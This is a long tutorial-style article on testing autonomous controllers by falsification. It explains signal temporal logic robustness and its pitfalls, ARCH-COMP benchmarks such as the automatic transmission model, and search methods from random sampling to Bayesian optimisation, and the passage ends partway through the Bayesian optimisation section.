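# Testing autonomous controllers by random and guided search, and what such tests can prove

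## The problem: a controller, a range of inputs and a requirement

An automatic controller is a program that reads sensors and issues commands to a machine. Adaptive cruise control sets a car's acceleration from a radar reading of the car ahead, and an artificial pancreas sets the flow of an insulin pump from a glucose sensor under the skin. Mistakes in such programs can kill, so before putting one into a product, engineers run it in simulation, connected to a mathematical model of the machine, and look for failures. They can choose the conditions of each run by hand, draw them at random, or use an algorithm that chooses them based on earlier runs. Engineers call the search for a run that breaks a written requirement *falsification*, and an input that causes such a run a *counterexample*. In formal verification, they instead try to prove mathematically that the model has no such run.

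The tester has to simulate the program and the machine together because each reacts to the other. For example, a dose of insulin lowers the next glucose reading, which changes the next dose, and a fault may appear only after many such rounds. This arrangement is called a *closed loop*. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, divides the model of it into the plant (the physical thing under control, such as a car or a patient's metabolism), the controller, and the environment, which covers whatever acts on the system from outside, such as wind, other drivers or meals. Plant and controller models are typically deterministic, so the same start and the same outside signals always produce the same run. The uncertainty is in the environment, and the tester has to specify an *input range* beforehand, which states how the system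 may start and what the environment may do.

### The transmission model

Researchers in this field have long tested their methods on a small car model. Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*, adapted it from a demonstration that comes with Simulink, a graphical modelling program. Some of its 69 blocks use lookup tables to compute engine speed and vehicle speed, and a chart of switching rules determines when the gearbox shifts among its four gears. The shifting rules are the controller, and the engine and vehicle are the plant.

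The car has two external inputs, the throttle and the brake. The brake signal also represents a varying load on the engine, such as a hill, which is presumably why its range extends well past 100. The car always starts at rest, so each run depends only on these two inputs.

The model is a fixture of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which research groups run their tools on shared problems. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give the input range as 0 to 100 for the throttle and 0 to 325 for the brake, and the rules let a test press both pedals at once. The first requirement on the list, AT1, reads

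□[0,20] (v < 120)

The box means "at every moment in the interval", so the speed v must stay below 120 miles per hour throughout the first 20 seconds. The notation comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. AT1 is a test problem for search tools, not a rule that any carmaker needs.

Whether a run meets a requirement can depend on the requirement's exact wording. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) compares two runs with the brake off. In the first, the driver holds full throttle and starts to ease off shortly before the 20 seconds are up. The car's speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20-second window and passes 120 just after it ends, so the run meets AT1. In the second, the driver never eases off, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, and the run violates AT1. An engineer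 would judge the two drives nearly equivalent. The margins below 120, about +0.4 and −0.2, are examples of the *robustness value*, which most search algorithms use to guide the search.

### From a signal to ten numbers

A driver can vary the pressure on a pedal in infinitely many ways over 20 seconds, but a search algorithm needs a finite list of numbers. Testers usually fix the signal's value at a few moments, called *control points*, and let a program fill in the rest, either by holding each value until the next point or by drawing a curve through them all. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak use 7 evenly spaced control points for the throttle and 3 for the brake over a run of 50 seconds, so each input is a vector of ten numbers, throttle values first. The failing drive is (100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0), and the near miss is (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The throttle points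 are about 8.3 seconds apart, so the third falls at 16.7 seconds. In the near miss, the throttle curve falls towards zero from that point, and the reduced throttle over the last three of the first 20 seconds leaves the car half a mile per hour short of the speed it needed to fail the test.

This step already excludes some inputs. With throttle points 8.3 seconds apart, no vector can represent a driver who presses the accelerator twice in three seconds. The brake is even more restricted, with points 25 seconds apart. The official input range allows rapid changes in both signals, but the competition's rules explicitly let a tool search a subset of the allowed inputs to get a finite number of parameters. Prabhu and Savaliya describe the general trade-off in *Towards Efficient Input Space Exploration for Falsification*. With p control points on each of n input signals, the search has p · n numbers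 to set. A small p can miss violations that need a fast-changing input, but a large p makes the search harder.

Another requirement on the same car, AT51, shows how much the form of the input matters. Under AT51, a gearbox that has just shifted into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. In one version of the competition, each tool chooses the form of its input signals, while another prescribes signals that stay constant between evenly spaced points and then jump. Khandait and colleagues report that with the free choice, random sampling found a violation in 1 of 10 trials, after 923 runs. With the prescribed jumps, it succeeded in all 10, after about 20 runs on average. Which form works better depends on the requirement. For the matching requirement on second gear, random sampling took about 4 runs with the free form and 74 with the jumps.

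Another ARCH-COMP problem is a steam condenser with a neural-network controller. In an earlier comparison, every method that used the prescribed control points failed to find a violation. Other researchers had found a counterexample using a method with access to the model's internals, and Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Input Pulse Generators*, noticed that its input mostly switched between the two ends of the allowed range. They replaced the control points with a square wave and varied only its period. All 20 of their trials then found a violation, after 221 runs on average when they tried only extreme and random periods. The failing inputs were within the official range, but as the same researchers point out, too few control points can leave a search with no counterexample to find.

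Even ten numbers allow too many combinations to test them all. A grid with just 10 values for each number has 10^10 points, or 10 billion runs, which would take about 317 years at one second per run. Some industrial models take hours for a single simulation, and at one hour per run the same grid would take more than a million years. The competition, by comparison, stops each trial at 1,500 runs. Longer inputs make the grid much larger. In another ARCH-COMP problem, which has a line of five cars, the first car's two pedals take a new value every 5 seconds for 100 seconds. Each pedal therefore takes 20 values over the run, which gives 40 dimensions and a grid of 10^40 points.

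For AT1, a coarser grid would be enough. Testing only the lowest and highest values in each dimension takes 2^10 = 1,024 runs, and one of them is the full-throttle counterexample. Ramezani and colleagues remark that such corner inputs work well where the output rises or falls steadily with the input. A tester often cannot know beforehand whether the output behaves this way.

### Four questions about one model

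Let x be one complete choice of starting condition and input signals, and f(x) the run the simulator produces from it. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks a tester may take on and treat formal verification separately.

Falsification looks for any allowed input x, however odd, for which f(x) violates the requirement. For AT1, holding the accelerator to the floor for 20 seconds is one such input.

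*Most-likely-failure search* also needs a model p(x) of how likely each input is in real use (the *operating distribution*), which engineers take from recorded data or expert judgement. It looks for the failing input with the highest p(x). On the transmission model, this would be the most likely drive that exceeds 120 within the window. Since even full throttle barely exceeds 120 in that time, that drive is presumably close to full throttle too.

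*Failure-probability estimation* uses the same p(x) and asks for a single number, the chance that an input drawn from the operating distribution leads to a violation:

P_fail = E[ 1{f(x) violates the requirement} ]

The expression in braces is 1 for a failing run and 0 for a passing one, and E takes the average, weighting each input by its likelihood. Corso and colleagues identify this average as the important number for acceptance and certification. It can be tiny even when counterexamples exist, for example if drivers hardly ever keep the pedal down for 20 seconds. Finding the most likely single failure also reveals little about the average, because many unlikely failures can add up to a considerable chance.

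Formal verification means proving that f(x) meets the requirement for every allowed x. A single failing input makes that statement false, even if that input has negligible probability. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define verification as showing that the requirement holds for *all* starting states and input signals, and falsification as showing that it fails for *some* starting state and input signal. For a deterministic model with a fixed range and requirement, exactly one of these two claims is true. But procedures for both are best-effort, and failing to find a proof or a counterexample is inconclusive.

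### One failing run, many passing runs

A tester would like to claim that all allowed inputs are safe, but a single failing input refutes that claim. A failure is also easy to check, since anyone with the same model can feed in the same ten numbers and watch the speed. ARCH-COMP relies on this. Entrants submit their failing inputs, and an independent program checks that each is in the allowed range and breaks the requirement.

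Not all reported violations pass the check. One tool evaluates the output signals only at separate instants, so some of the violations it reported were not violations under the standard interpretation of the formula. In a fuel control problem, the checker rejected inputs because the throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees and the range allows only values below that. The actual values were slightly lower, but they were rounded up in the export file.

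So a counterexample is conclusive only for a given simulator, input range and written requirement, and it may stop being a counterexample if any of them changes. The range deserves particular care, because a search algorithm will exploit whatever the range permits. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) points out that a failing input that ignores real constraints on the signals may be unrealistic and therefore useless. In the competition, a violation of a gear-shifting rule counts even if both pedals are pressed to the floor. A carmaker might well dismiss that result, and would have done better to exclude such inputs before the search began.

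Requirements also differ in whether a test run can refute them. If a rule says that something bad must never happen, a run violates it as soon as the bad thing happens. But if a rule says that something good must happen *eventually*, with no deadline, no finite run can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later. Corso and colleagues note that showing a violation of such a rule takes a formal argument. The ARCH-COMP requirements avoid this difficulty because they all have time limits.

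Passing runs cannot prove that a model meets a requirement. In the 2026 competition, ten trials of random sampling with up to 1,500 runs each found no violation of AT1, although the model violates it when the driver simply keeps the pedal down. Luck is part of the problem, but so is logic, because for any finite set of passing inputs, one can construct a second model that behaves identically on all of them and fails on some other input.

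A finer grid still leaves inputs untested. Another benchmark tests a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, and its only inputs are the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw at the start of the run. Trying ten values of each takes 1,000 runs, which is easy to do, but even a million runs would leave gaps between neighbouring points. To draw conclusions about the gaps, the tester needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how much the run can change when the input changes slightly. An assumption about how the test inputs were chosen can instead give a statistical bound on the probability of failure, which is weaker than showing that the controller meets the requirement for all inputs.

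### Black boxes and white boxes

What a tester can do also depends on how much of the system the tester can see. Corso and colleagues call a system a *black box* if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so the tester can only supply inputs and record outputs. A *white box* is a system one can describe analytically or in a formal modelling language, and grey boxes lie in between.

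The labels depend as much on the tester as on the system. Anyone can open the transmission model and read its shifting rules, yet most of the competing tools use only its inputs and outputs. ATheNA's developers studied the model and wrote hints for each requirement; the hint for AT1 favours high throttle during the first 17 seconds and low brake. Proving something about a model is much harder than reading it. In 2015 Hoxha and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could verify their requirements on this model, although it is small. The equations are nonlinear, the lookup tables multiply the number of cases that a proof must cover, and the timing of a gear shift depends on the state of the car, the pedals and the clock.

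Controllers that contain large neural networks are harder still. Researchers have proved properties of small networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for this, and leave them to black-box testing. Cameras and other rich sensors add to the difficulty, because the controller's input then depends on a whole simulated scene. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* studies such systems and assumes as little as possible about the controller.

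Sometimes the obstacle is commercial secrecy. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a search for failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system in which the testers could not see the simulator's state and controlled it only through the seed of its random-number generator. The post recommends this kind of access for organisations that do not want to reveal how their system works. Requirements can be secret too. Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues (2020) had to disguise the Volvo Cars requirements they shared in *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications* and rebuild them around the transmission model, and they could not say exactly what they had changed.

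## Measuring how close a run came to failure

A pass or fail verdict gives a search little guidance. A drive that peaks at 60 miles per hour and one that peaks at 119.6 both pass AT1, but the second came much closer to a violation, so a search would do better to try inputs similar to that drive's next. The robustness value measures this closeness. A program computes it from the formula and the recorded run alone, so the tester does not need to know how the controller works.

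### From a formula to a number

STL builds requirements from *atoms*, which are comparisons that are true or false at a single moment, such as v < 120. "Not", "and" and "or" combine atoms in the usual way, and three operators add time:

- □[a,b] φ ("always") means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- ◇[a,b] φ ("eventually") means that φ holds at one or more moments in that interval.
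- φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some moment in that interval, and φ holds from now up to that moment.

Operators can be nested. One requirement in the five-car problem is □[0,70] ◇[0,30] (y5 − y4 ≥ 15), where y4 and y5 are the positions of the last two cars. For every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between these cars must be at least 15 at some point in the following 30 seconds.

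The robustness value follows the structure of the formula. Write ρ(φ, t) for the value of φ at time t of a given run. The value of an atom is its margin, so v < 120 has the value 120 − v(t). The remaining rules are:

- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) = the larger of the two
- ρ(□[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
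- ρ(◇[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum over the same interval
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over t′ in that interval, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of φ's value between t and t′

The "until" rule considers every moment at which the wait for ψ could end. For each moment, it takes the smaller of ψ's margin then and φ's lowest margin before it. The rule then returns the largest of these values. Robustness has other definitions, but according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), this max/min version is the most common in testing and monitoring.

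For AT1, the rules give the minimum of 120 − v(t) over the first 20 seconds, which is 120 minus the top speed in that window. This value is 120 − 119.58 = +0.42 for the near miss described earlier and 120 − 120.21 = −0.21 for the full-throttle run. In both runs, the minimum occurs at exactly 20 seconds.

A run with a positive value meets the requirement, and one with a negative value violates it. A run with value zero may do either. For example, a run that peaks at exactly 120 has the value zero whether the requirement is "below 120" or "at most 120", but it violates the first and meets the second.

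Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, state a theorem about the size of the number. If a run has the value ε, every other run that stays within |ε| of it at every moment gets the same verdict. Any speed curve that stays less than 0.42 miles per hour from the near miss therefore also passes AT1. The theorem covers output signals but not inputs, so a slight change in the throttle could in principle shift the speed by more than 0.42 miles per hour. Abbas and colleagues also recommend looking for runs with low positive values in designs already proved correct, because such runs reveal thin safety margins.

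### An implication

AT6a is a conditional requirement on the same car:

(□[0,30] ω < 3000) → (□[0,4] v < 35)

If the engine speed ω stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 miles per hour for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so the value is the larger of two terms. The engine term is the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and the speed term is 35 minus the car's top speed in the first 4 seconds. The four drives below use invented figures to show the arithmetic.

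| Drive | Peak rpm, 30 s | Top speed, 4 s | Engine term | Speed term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,200 | 33 | +1,200 | +2 | +1,200 |
| B | 4,200 | 20 | +1,200 | +15 | +1,200 |
| C | 2,900 | 33 | −100 | +2 | +2 |
| D | 2,900 | 36 | −100 | −1 | −1 |

Only drive D violates AT6a, because a violation needs both terms to be negative. The engine term sets the value in drives A and B, and the speed term sets it in C and D.

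### Signals on different scales

Drives A and B have the same value, although A came within 2 miles per hour of breaking the speed limit and B was 15 away. This happens because the speed and engine terms are in different units. The speed term can never exceed 35, so the engine term alone determines the result whenever the engine peaks above 3,035 rpm. Researchers call this the *scale problem*. It can also send a search in the wrong direction. Pressing the accelerator less is the simplest way to lower the peak engine speed, but it also slows the car in the first 4 seconds, when a violation needs it to be fast.

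*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) tested Breach, a widely used falsification tool, on versions of the same requirements that differed only in a scaling factor. In some cases, changing the factor reduced Breach's successful trials from 30 to none. The paper's own method picks one half of a formula at a time and judges it by relative progress. Its success rate stayed similar across scaling factors.

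An obvious remedy is to normalise the margins, for example by dividing each by its limit. Drive A then has an engine term of 1,200/3,000 = 0.40 and a speed term of 2/35 ≈ 0.06, so its value is 0.40. Drive B has 0.40 and 15/35 ≈ 0.43, so its value is 0.43, and A now correctly ranks as closer to a violation. But the tester has to choose the divisors, and the Breach results suggest that a poor choice can ruin the search. The value also no longer has a physical unit, and it still depends only on the larger term, so drive A would still have a value of 0.40 if it had reached 34 miles per hour instead of 33.

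*QB-robustness* avoids comparing the terms. ForeSee, the competition tool that uses it, selects a sequence of sub-formulas, computes margins only for those, and checks only whether the rest are true or false. On AT6a, it could compute a margin for the speed half and only check whether the engine stayed below 3,000 rpm. Khandait and colleagues note that some sequences work better than others, so ForeSee has to search over parts of the formula as well as over inputs, which uses up simulations.

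QB-robustness may also make reported violations harder to check. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, could not confirm all the violations ForeSee reported, and attributed most of the discrepancies to a mismatch with QB-robustness. They wanted further investigation, because in principle the method should not report wrong results.

### Gears and flat plateaus

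AT51, which requires a gearbox that has just shifted into first to stay there for 2.5 seconds, has a different problem. Its atoms have no natural margin, because the car is either in first gear or not. Ernst and colleagues report that some tools score such an atom as +1 or −1 and others as plus or minus infinity. Taking minima, maxima and negatives of +1 and −1 can only produce +1 or −1, so every passing run gets the same value, whether the gearbox stays in first for 2.6 seconds or 20.

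This leaves the search on a plateau, where nothing indicates which passing run to build on. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, whose tool uses a language model to propose inputs, compared three such models. No input from any of them violated AT51, and only one model produced a violation of the matching rule for fourth gear, in one trial of ten. The researchers attribute the greater difficulty of the gear rules to the plateaus. However, random sampling quickly finds violations of AT51 when the pedal signals jump between constant values, so a plateau does not make violations rare.

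Abbas and colleagues use the model's switching structure to restore a slope to the measure. They draw the controller's modes as a graph, with an arrow for each allowed switch, and measure a run by two numbers. The first is the fewest switches needed to reach the target mode, and the second is the distance of the continuous signals from triggering the next switch on that shortest path. The first number takes priority, and the second breaks ties. In a gearbox that shifts one gear at a time, a car in fourth gear is three switches from first, and it gets closer to the next switch as its speed falls towards the downshift threshold.

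This requires the tester to know the modes and the switching conditions, which a black-box tester does not. Even when the tester has the model, the distance to a switching condition can be impossible to compute, so Abbas and colleagues also offer a version that only counts switches. When they used this version on the transmission, it found violations of one requirement in 94 of 100 trials, against 55 for random sampling, but neither method found any violations of another requirement. Counting switches still leaves plateaus, though smaller ones, because all runs the same number of switches away get the same score.

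### One moment out of thousands

The competition records the transmission's outputs every 0.01 seconds, which gives 2,001 samples in AT1's window, but the robustness value depends on only one of them. A car that reaches 119 once and a car that cruises at 119 for ten seconds both get +1, although the second driver has many more opportunities to exceed the limit.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compute the robustness together with the moment whose signal value determines it, which they call the *critical time*. With nested operators, the critical time is the moment that determines the inner operator's value. In their example, □[0,10] ◇[1,3] (x ≥ 0), the outer minimum falls at 2 seconds, but the signal value that determines it occurs at 3 seconds. Lowering the signal there reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

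Their experiments suggest that the discarded information is often useful. A small language model given only the scores, the signal names and the formula needed 33.9 runs on average to violate AT6a, and it failed in one trial of ten. Adding sampled output values reduced the average to 15.3 runs, and adding the critical time reduced it to 9.7, with no failed trials. On one of the five-car requirements, however, the same additions reduced the number of successful trials from 3 in 10 to none.

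Another approach is to replace the minimum with a formula to which every moment contributes. One can use averages, or smooth versions of minimum and maximum, which also suit algorithms that follow slopes. A standard smooth minimum of n margins m₁, …, mₙ is

−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·mₙ))

The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum, but it can fall below it by up to ln(n)/k. With 2,001 samples and k = 10, the error can reach 0.76, which is enough to make the near miss's margin of +0.42 negative. A larger k reduces the error but brings back the original problem, because the lowest margin again dominates the sum. A plain average can be too high instead. In the full-throttle run, the car spends nearly all of the 20 seconds well below 120, so its average margin is positive even though the run is a violation. A tester can use such measures to guide the search, but should use the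 exact rules to decide whether a run failed.

### Between the samples

The exact rules apply to a continuous signal, but a computer has only samples of it and can miss what happens between them. The resulting error depends on the operator. If a tool checks "always v < 120" only at the samples, it can miss a brief excess, but any excess it finds is real. For "eventually", the tool can miss the only moment when the condition holds and report a violation that never happened.

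This is how FalCAuN reported violations that the competition's validator rejected. FalCAuN converts each output signal into a string of symbols, one per time step, and checks the formula on the string. In 2021 it reported violations of AT6a in 46 of 50 trials, and the validator confirmed 12. For two related requirements with different speed limits and time windows, it reported violations in 49 of 50 trials and 77 of 100 trials, and the validator confirmed none.

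AT6a contains only "always" operators, but the first is the condition of an "if", so a run meets AT6a if the engine *eventually* reaches 3,000 rpm, even in a short peak between two samples. If the car exceeds 35 miles per hour at a sample, that part of the violation is real, so the error was presumably in the engine speed.

Ernst and colleagues put the average robustness on these requirements at about 18 and regard the runs as near misses. Whether 18 is near depends on the signal. An engine running 18 rpm over a limit of 3,000 rpm has exceeded it by 0.6%, but a car 18 miles per hour short of 35 has reached only about half that speed. If the error was in the engine speed, "near miss" is a fair description.

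Khandait and colleagues report that FalCAuN now accounts for the highest and lowest values between samples, which prevents the error unless the formula has nested time operators. It still needs steps short enough for the formula's time bounds, so it cannot handle a fuel control requirement with a 0.05-second interval. Its steps are 2 seconds long on the transmission.

A limit on how fast the signal can change also limits how far the true peak can exceed the highest sample. Every moment is within half a step of a sample, so if the speed changes by at most L per second and samples are d seconds apart, the difference is at most L · d/2. Suppose the car's speed can change by at most 20 miles per hour each second. With samples every 0.01 seconds, the difference is at most 0.1 miles per hour, so the near miss at +0.42 remains a pass. With samples every 2 seconds, the difference could be as much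 as 20 miles per hour.

The simulator adds its own numerical error, because it only approximates the solution of the model's equations. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a simulated run whose value falls within some band around zero proves neither a pass nor a violation, and that the band's width is often unknown.

### A wrong measure or a wrong requirement

The scale problem, plateaus and single-moment scores slow a search or send it to the wrong inputs, but they do not change which runs count as violations as long as the sign of the value is correct. An error in the requirement does change which runs count as violations, and a better measure cannot correct that error.

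Errors of this kind also appeared in the 2021 validation. One of Breach's results failed the check because someone had copied the STL formula incorrectly. For another requirement, the validator used wrong time bounds and input signals, carried over from an earlier setup of the tool FalStar, and so rejected correct results from other tools.

The published formulas for CC4, one of the five-car requirements, also differ between years. The 2021 report has □[0,65] ◇[0,30] □[0,20] (y5 − y4 ≥ 8), and the 2026 report replaces □[0,20] with □[0,5]. A gap that stays at 8 or more for 20 seconds also does so for 5, so every run that meets the 2021 formula meets the 2026 one, but not the other way round. If a tool finds a violation of CC4 in one year but not the other, the change in formula may be the reason.

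## Algorithms that search for a failing input

A search algorithm uses the robustness values of earlier runs to choose the next input. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolbox built around the loop that most falsification tools share. An optimiser proposes a list of numbers, the toolbox turns them into input signals and runs the model, and a monitor computes the robustness value and returns it to the optimiser. In falsification mode, the search stops at the first negative value. A tester may instead let it continue until the budget runs out, to see how bad a violation can get. The algorithms below differ mainly in what they store from earlier runs.

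### Uniform random sampling

Uniform random sampling stores nothing. It draws every number evenly from its range, whatever happened before. If a share v of the input range leads to violations (the *failing volume*), each run has a chance v of failing, and the chance of at least one counterexample in n runs is

1 − (1 − v)^n

If each independent random run has probability v of finding a counterexample, the first one takes 1/v runs on average, but the number varies widely. The chance of finding one within 1/v runs is only about 63%, and reaching 95% takes about three times as many runs.

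Suppose a violation on the transmission model needed each of the ten control values to lie in a particular 30% of its range. Only 0.3^10 of possible inputs, or about 6 in a million, would fail, and random sampling would need about 170,000 runs on average to find one. That would take two days at one second per run, or 19 years at one hour per run. Within the competition's limit of 1,500 runs, the chance of finding a violation would be 0.9%. Extra dimensions slow random sampling only if the violation depends on them. If only three of the ten values mattered, 0.3^3 = 2.7% of possible inputs would fail, and the average would drop to about 37 runs.

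AT1, the 120-mile-per-hour limit, is much harder than this example. Even full throttle without braking exceeds the limit by only 0.21, so the four throttle values and two brake values that affect the first 20 seconds must all be close to their extremes. If "close" meant within 5% of the range, failing inputs would fill 0.05^6 of the input space, and random sampling would take 64 million runs on average to find one. The 5% is a guess, but the estimate shows why random sampling can miss this violation, even though any driver would think to try full throttle.

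*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) measures a problem's difficulty by the percentage of random runs that violate the requirement, which is an estimate of v. Random sampling does not use the robustness value, so plateaus, jumps and misleading slopes in that value do not affect it. It performs poorly only when failing inputs make up a small part of the input space.

*On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) combines random points with the corner inputs described earlier and recommends the mixture as a baseline that more sophisticated methods should beat. Including the corners adds little work when the input consists of ten numbers, but an input of 64 numbers has about 18 billion billion corners.

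### Simulated annealing

The oldest guided method in wide use is a random walk that stores one input and its score. Let ρ(x) be the robustness value of the run that input x produces. In the version that Abbas and colleagues use, the loop is:

```
x ← a random input; run it and compute ρ(x)
while ρ(x) ≥ 0 and the budget allows another run:
    x′ ← a random change to x, within the input range
    run x′ and compute ρ(x′)
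    α ← exp(−β · (ρ(x′) − ρ(x)))
    r ← a random number between 0 and 1
    if r ≤ α: x ← x′
```

If the new input scores lower, α is above 1, so the walk always moves there. If it scores higher, the walk moves with probability α, which falls as the increase grows. The positive number β sets how strict the rule is. The table shows four iterations on AT1 with β = 0.1. The speeds and random draws are invented.

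| Run | Change to the input | Top speed, 20 s | ρ(x′) | α | r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random start | 70 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 2 | More throttle at the start | 88 | 32 | above 1 | – | Accept |
| 3 | Light braking | 81 | 39 | 0.50 | 0.31 | Accept |
| 4 | More throttle at 8 and 17 s | 104 | 16 | above 1 | – | Accept |
| 5 | Heavy braking at the start | 64 | 56 | 0.02 | 0.62 | Reject |

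In run 3 the walk moved to a worse input. Such moves let it leave a *local minimum*, an input that scores better than all its neighbours but is not a counterexample. They can also take the walk away from an input that is close to failing. If the walk had reached a margin of 1 mile per hour, β = 0.1 would still accept a move that raised the margin by 5 miles per hour 61% of the time, so the walk would soon drift away. With β = 2 it would almost never accept that move, but it could hardly leave a local minimum either.

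Simulated annealing is named after the process in metallurgy where slow cooling lets a metal settle into a low-energy state. The classical version imitates this by raising β on a fixed schedule. Abbas and colleagues instead raise β when the walk accepts too many proposals and lower it when the walk rejects too many, aiming for about one acceptance per rejection. This also adapts β to the units of the robustness value. With β = 0.1, a proposal that is worse by 100 rpm on an engine requirement would give α = 0.00005, so a β that suits speeds would nearly halt a search on engine revolutions. Adjusting β does not solve the scale problem inside a formula, where one term hides another.

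How the search proposes new inputs matters as much as the rule for accepting them. Abbas and colleagues draw a line in a random direction through the current input, then pick a random point on the part of the line within the allowed range. This *hit-and-run* scheme never proposes a forbidden input, but it works poorly in corners. From an exact corner of a ten-dimensional box, a line can enter the box only if its direction has one of 2 sign patterns out of 1,024. AT1's full-throttle counterexample is such a corner.

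On a plateau, ρ(x′) equals ρ(x), so α is 1 and the walk accepts every proposed move and wanders. Plateaus can occur with continuous outputs as well as with gears and other discrete ones. Ramezani describes an adaptive cruise controller that must keep a safe distance from the car ahead, with two accelerations of that car as the only inputs. In 400 runs on a grid, a block of inputs had the same robustness value. In that block, the lead car speeds up and stays fast while the following car has a speed limit, so the gap only grows. The smallest margin therefore always occurs at time zero, before the inputs have had any effect. Two other scoring rules gave that block a slope, but one of them pointed away from the failing inputs in another part of the grid.

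The walk can fail for a different reason when a narrow failing region lies inside a broad, safe-looking area, because it follows the scores into a wider basin and stays there. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, which still uses annealing in 2026, treats 300 iterations without a new lowest value as a hint that the search is in a local minimum. The search would also stop finding lower values on a plateau, or at the true minimum of a model that has no counterexamples.

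An engineer who understands the model can replace the score with a handwritten hint. Khandait and colleagues explain that ATheNA, whose hint for AT1 was mentioned earlier, runs annealing on a weighted average of the robustness value and the hint. For AT51, the rule about staying in first gear, the robustness value has weight zero. The search instead looks for inputs with the first three throttle values close to 35, 0 and 50 and with hard braking. This removes the plateau, but someone who has studied the gearbox has to write the hint.

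### Cross-entropy and CMA-ES

The *cross-entropy method* stores a probability distribution over inputs instead of a single input. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, gives the procedure. The tester draws a batch of inputs from a starting distribution, usually a bell-shaped Gaussian, and runs them all. The best few, called the *elites*, determine the next distribution. For a Gaussian, its new centre μ and its new spread and tilt Σ are the average and covariance of the m elites x₁, …, xₘ:

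μ = (1/m) · Σᵢ xᵢ

Σ = (1/m) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The tester then draws another batch and repeats. On AT1, the elites of the first batch would probably have more throttle and less brake than average, so the second batch would start from there and its elites would have still more throttle and less brake. The method was developed to estimate the probability of rare events, but it also works as a plain search.

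According to Moss, the method works only if the starting distribution is wide enough to cover the failing region and each batch is large enough to represent the landscape. With few runs and many local minima, the elites tend to come from the broadest basin, the distribution shrinks around it, and later batches no longer reach anything else. Small elite sets cause another problem because of the formula for Σ. Ten points in ten dimensions always lie in a flat nine-dimensional slice, so with only ten elites, every later batch stays in that slice and cannot reach a counterexample outside it. But a budget of 1,500 runs allows only 15 rounds at 100 runs per batch, so there is little room for larger batches.

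Moss's own variants make better use of each run. One fits a model that is quick to evaluate to all the runs in the batch, including those the ordinary method discards, and uses it to score ten times as many candidates without simulating them. The other places a separate Gaussian around each elite, so the search can follow several basins at once. Moss tested both on an artificial landscape with 49 Gaussian dips, only one of which is the global minimum.

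CMA-ES (*covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy*) also samples from a Gaussian, but changes it gradually. The centre moves to an average of the best inputs, weighted towards the better ones. The new covariance combines the old one with the directions of recent successful steps, which keeps it from collapsing after one small batch. A separate step size grows when the centre keeps moving in the same direction and shrinks when its successive moves cancel out.

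Both methods use only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every robustness value by 1,000 does not affect the search. On a plateau, the scores are tied, so the choice of elites is arbitrary. ForeSee, the tool that computes margins for only part of a formula, uses CMA-ES because its developers found that it outperformed other optimisers. ForeSee runs CMA-ES for ten generations on one selection of sub-formulas, then uses the result to help choose the next one.

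### Bayesian optimisation

When each run is expensive, it pays to think longer between runs. *Bayesian optimisation* stores every run and fits a surrogate model to them, usually a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the robustness value of an untried input together with its uncertainty. Let X be the inputs already tried and **r** the list of their robustness values. A function k(x, x′), the *kernel*, states how strongly the values of two inputs should resemble each other, and K collects these numbers for whole sets of inputs. For a new input x*, the prediction and its variance are

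μ(x*) = K(x*, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · **r**

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − K(x*, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · K(X, x*)

A common kernel is k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs in suitable units. After a single run with value r, the formulas give a prediction of k·r with variance 1 − k². At the tried input, k is 1 and the prediction is exact. At distance 1, the prediction is 0.61·r with variance 0.63. Far from the tried input, the run has almost no effect on the prediction.

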